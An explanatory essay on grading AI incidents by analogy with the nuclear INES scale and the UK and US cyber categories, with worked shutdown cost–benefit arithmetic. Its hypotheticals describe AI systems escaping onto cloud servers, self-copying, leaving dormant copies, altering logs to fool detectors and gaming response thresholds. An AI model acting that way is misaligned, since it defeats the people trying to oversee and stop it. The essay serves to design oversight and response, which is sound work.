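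The IAEA intends INES for communicating with the public and says in the manual that nobody should use it to decide on emergency action. It explains why in *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014). Officials rate events in hindsight, but emergency workers have to protect people in advance. The rating also leaves out the weather, the population density and how many people the authorities can move, all of which affect decisions such as whether to evacuate a town. As of 2017, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, did not require plants to use INES when they classified events or notified people off site.

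The Fukushima accident of 2011 shows how imprecise an early rating can be. The tsunami flooded the backup generators, and once the batteries ran out, the operators had no working instruments. They knew that cooling had failed, which justified Level 3, but not whether the fuel had melted, which could have meant Level 5, or how much radioactive material had escaped, which could have meant Level 7. The IAEA concludes that the rating in the first days was somewhere between 3 and 7. Emergency workers could not have waited for a more precise rating before responding.

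### The cyber scales

Governments use severity grades to organise their response to cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has six categories, with Category 1 the most serious. The table is based on NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023).

| Category | What the attack does | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1: national emergency | Disrupts essential services for a sustained period or affects national security, with severe consequences or deaths | Ministers provide strategic leadership, and the NCSC coordinates the technical work |
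| 2: highly significant | Seriously affects central government, essential services, the economy or much of the population | The NCSC leads and can escalate to ministers |
| 3: significant | Seriously affects a large organisation or local government, or poses a considerable risk to central government or essential services | The NCSC leads, with the National Crime Agency if needed |
| 4: substantial | Seriously affects a medium-sized organisation, or poses a considerable risk to a large one or to local government | The NCSC or law enforcement leads |
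| 5: moderate | Hits a small organisation, poses a considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or shows early signs of targeting a large one or the government | Law enforcement leads, usually a regional unit or local force |
| 6: localised | Hits an individual, or shows early signs of targeting a small or medium-sized organisation | Local police lead |

An incident's category determines who contacts a local council. According to the Local Government Association's *Reporting to the NCSC*, a council should expect to deal with central government, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency after a Category 2 or 3 incident. In less severe cases, the NCSC typically passes the details to the National Crime Agency, which assigns a regional unit or the local police.

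The United States has a similar system, in which Level 5 is the most serious. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, describes the response at each level. Some national coordination may begin at Level 2, and a Level 3 incident typically activates the whole plan. CISA leads efforts to help victims protect their systems, the Justice Department and the FBI pursue the attackers, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence.

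These grades determine who responds to an incident much more than what the responders do. When Britain introduced its categories in 2018, Computer Weekly reported that each response would still involve individual judgement. The American draft likewise lets the responding agencies set priorities and decide when to act.

The American levels also depend on likely harm. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* place an incident at the top level if it poses an imminent threat to people's lives, large-scale critical infrastructure or the stability of the national government. If an AI system locked staff out of a chemical plant that was likely to explode within hours, the incident could be graded an emergency immediately. A scale of realised harm would still give it the lowest grade because no harm had occurred yet.

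An AI scale could copy this arrangement, but the cyber plans would cover only some AI incidents. Under the American definition, a cyber incident has to endanger computers, networks, the infrastructure they control or the information on them. The visa applications that one of Anthropic's models filed probably don't qualify, because the model used an ordinary public form and the State Department said its systems were not compromised. The plans' division of work is also awkward for AI, because the FBI pursues the attacker when criminals break in, but when a company's own model breaks in by accident, responders mostly need the company's engineers.

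### Provisional grades

A cyber incident can get its first grade within two hours of being identified. CISA's guidelines give a civilian federal agency one hour to report after its security team identifies an incident. The agency provides its best estimates and sends corrections as it learns more, and CISA returns a risk rating within an hour of receiving the report. For national-level incidents, the draft plan has a group of agencies agree on the severity, and the National Security Council decides if they can't. The NCSC's description of its categories does not explain how the NCSC revises them.

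The IAEA has given different advice on what a provisional rating should measure. Its 2009 manual says the rating should reflect what has happened so far, even if a large release of radioactive material is still possible. In its 2014 guidance, it recommends basing the rating on the best judgement of how the event will end. If a reactor had lost its cooling but its fuel was still intact, the manual would point to Level 3, while the guidance could justify Level 5 or higher.

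The 2014 guidance also says that when officials revise a rating, they should explain whether the situation has changed or they have learned more about it, and whether the new rating is still provisional. They should make it final only when they are confident that it won't change, which will probably be after the emergency has ended. If they are very uncertain, they can give a range or say that the rating is "at least Level 3".

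A range of grades would suit AI incidents well. If an agent has copied itself to an unknown number of servers and done no damage, responders could call it "at least a deviation, possibly a bounded loss". That would reflect the uncertainty better than either grade alone, and other organisations would know to prepare for the worse outcome.

### A 2% chance of losing $100 billion

Suppose an AI system has escaped onto a cloud company's servers and done $1 million of damage. Experts think there is a 2% chance that it will go on to cause losses of $100 billion. Shutting down the servers would prevent those losses but cost $500 million.

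The expected loss is 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion. That is four times the cost of the shutdown, so responders should go ahead with it. However, the incident has done only $1 million of harm so far, which makes it a deviation, the lowest grade on Apollo's scale. The shutdown would do 500 times as much damage, so anyone who went by the grade would leave the servers running.

The break-even probability is the cost of the shutdown divided by the loss it would prevent:

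$500 million / $100 billion = 0.5%

Responders therefore only need to judge whether the chance of disaster is above or below 0.5%. The experts' figure could be almost four times too high without changing the decision.

The shutdown might not work, perhaps because the system has copies elsewhere. At a 2% risk, the shutdown is still worthwhile if it has more than a 25% chance of preventing the loss, since 25% of the $2 billion expected loss is $500 million, the cost of the shutdown.

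Waiting may be better than acting immediately, though. Suppose that a day's investigation would show for certain whether the system was going to cause the disaster. Responders could then shut the servers down only in the 2% of cases where they needed to. The danger is that a shutdown might come too late by then. If *q* is the chance of that in a truly dangerous case, the expected cost of waiting is:

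0.02 × [*q* × $100 billion + (1 − *q*) × $500 million]

This is less than $500 million as long as *q* is below about 25%. So if the system is running only on a few known machines, responders should probably investigate first. If it is spreading quickly, they should shut the servers down. Their estimate of the disaster's probability is the same in both cases, so a grade based on harm cannot distinguish them, but a separate rating for how fast the system is becoming harder to stop could.

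The calculation also depends on who pays. The cloud company would pay much of the $500 million, while most of the benefit would go to other people. The company might reasonably refuse to act on a 2% risk unless a government ordered the shutdown or agreed to compensate it.

### What false alarms cost

In 49 out of 50 incidents like this one, the disaster would not happen even if the servers kept running. Shutting them down every time would cost $25 billion over 50 incidents and prevent one $100 billion loss on average, so the policy is still worthwhile.

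The policy might lose political support, however. The first ten shutdowns would have an 82% chance of all being false alarms (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). In that case, the policy would have cost $5 billion without preventing anything. Even a shutdown that did prevent a disaster could look like a false alarm, since nobody would see the disaster.

Repeated false alarms could also make later shutdowns less effective. Suppose each one annoyed the companies involved and made the next shutdown 10% less likely to work. After 14 false alarms, the chance of success would fall from 100% to about 23%, below the 25% needed to make a shutdown worthwhile at a 2% risk. The 10% figure is illustrative, but responders should count lost cooperation among the harms of each shutdown.

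Nuclear experience gives some indirect support for this worry. The IAEA warns in the 2014 guidance that officials lose trust whether they raise or lower a provisional rating, and that frequent changes make them look as though they don't understand the situation. But this warning is about announcements, and a mistaken shutdown would do much more damage than a mistaken announcement.

Even accurate detectors give mostly false alarms when dangerous incidents are rare. Suppose that one in 5,000 incidents is dangerous, and that a detector flags 99% of dangerous incidents and 1% of harmless ones. In 5,000 incidents, it would flag about 50 harmless ones and, almost certainly, the dangerous one, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

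A second check that was as accurate as the detector and made its mistakes independently would clear 99% of the harmless incidents that the detector had flagged. About two-thirds of the remaining alarms would then be correct. However, both checks might make the same mistake, for example if both relied on logs that the AI system had altered. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as network traffic that the system could not have changed.

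### What to include in a usable grade

Anyone who designs a grading scale has to decide how much weight to give possible harm. Under the British categories, a considerable risk of harm generally ranks one step below the harm itself. An attack that seriously affects a large organisation is Category 3, a considerable risk to one is Category 4, and early signs of an attack are Category 5. INES caps near-misses much lower. An event that could have reached Level 7 gets Level 3 at most if safety measures failed but the barriers held and nobody was harmed.

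The low ceiling makes sense for a public scale, because people should be able to trust that an event labelled an "accident" was one. It would be dangerous in a scale for deciding how to respond, because the worst outcomes matter even when unlikely. An AI scale could serve both purposes by recording actual harm and possible harm separately, with a rough probability for the possible harm.

Designers also have to choose between one number and several. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, the American system gives an incident eight ratings, including one for recoverability, then multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to get a score from 0 to 100. A single score makes it easy to rank many incidents, but an average can hide an extreme rating. If the weights were equal, an incident rated 100 for recoverability, because nobody could undo it, and 10 for everything else would score only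 about 21. INES avoids this by taking the highest of its ratings.

CISA also has agencies report recoverability separately, using four levels: predictable with existing resources, predictable with extra resources, unpredictable, and impossible. An AI scale could adopt these levels almost unchanged, but it would need another rating for whether people can stop the system, because an agent can be easy to stop even after it has done irreparable damage.

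The company whose system caused an incident should not control its grade. The IAEA observes that a plant's operator may know the most about an event but may not be the most trusted source. It adds that operators can face pressure to rate events too low, and that regulators may be tempted to rate them too high. In Britain, only the NCSC and law enforcement assign categories to cyber incidents. The Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure* leaves out the full definitions because public bodies only have to report their incidents, not grade them. The rule of thumb for reporting is "if in doubt notify".

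The grade of an AI incident should be easier to raise than to lower. Any engineer on duty at a developer could raise a provisional grade, since a delay might let the system spread. Lowering it could require agreement from somebody outside the company, such as a regulator or an independent evaluator. An AI model might help with a quick first estimate. The MIT AI Incident Tracker reports that its language model agrees with expert consensus on severity about as well as two experts agree with each other. But that model works from written reports, and there may be very few of those in the first hour of an incident.

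Lowering the grade should also require evidence that the danger has passed. Inactivity is not enough, because a hostile system could, as Gruetzemacher warns, leave dormant copies on other devices and restart once people relaxed their restrictions. Responders would want to account for every known copy, search for others using records the system could not have altered, and cancel every password and access key it could have obtained. They should also lift the restrictions in one place first, as a test. As this evidence comes in, the rating for possible harm should fall, but the record of realised harm should change only if somebody finds a mistake in it.

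### Automatic triggers

The main argument for letting a grade trigger a response automatically is that some AI incidents could unfold faster than people can meet and decide. A trigger would also reduce hesitation. An official who orders a $500 million shutdown knows it will cost that much but may never be able to prove it was necessary, so the official may be tempted to wait for more evidence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues present their warning method partly as a way to agree on responses before an incident crosses a critical threshold, when nobody yet has a particular company's losses in mind.

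If an automatic trigger measures realised harm, the response may start weeks too late. If it measures possible harm, somebody usually has to estimate that harm, so the trigger is no longer fully automatic. A capable AI system might also keep its behaviour just below the threshold, or cross it on purpose to make people shut down something important.

Automatic consequences would also create pressure to lower the grade. The IAEA has found that the more people use INES ratings to judge performance, the more pressure there may be to justify a lower rating. It also warns that people can waste time arguing about the rating. If a Level 3 rating automatically closed a company's data centre, the company would have a strong reason to argue for Level 2.

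Automatic triggers are easiest to justify when a false alarm costs little. Suppose that pausing one agent for an hour costs $10,000 and would prevent the same $100 billion loss. The break-even probability is one in ten million, and a thousand false alarms would cost only $10 million, so waiting for a meeting would be hard to justify. For the $500 million shutdown, a trigger could instead call the responsible officials together immediately and give them the evidence, which is closer to how the cyber levels work.

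An automatic pause could be combined with a human decision. The pause would stop the system while somebody ran a second check, and officials could then decide whether a larger shutdown was necessary. Before pausing or shutting down an agent that helps run a hospital or a power grid, operators would need a tested backup and staff who still knew how to use it.
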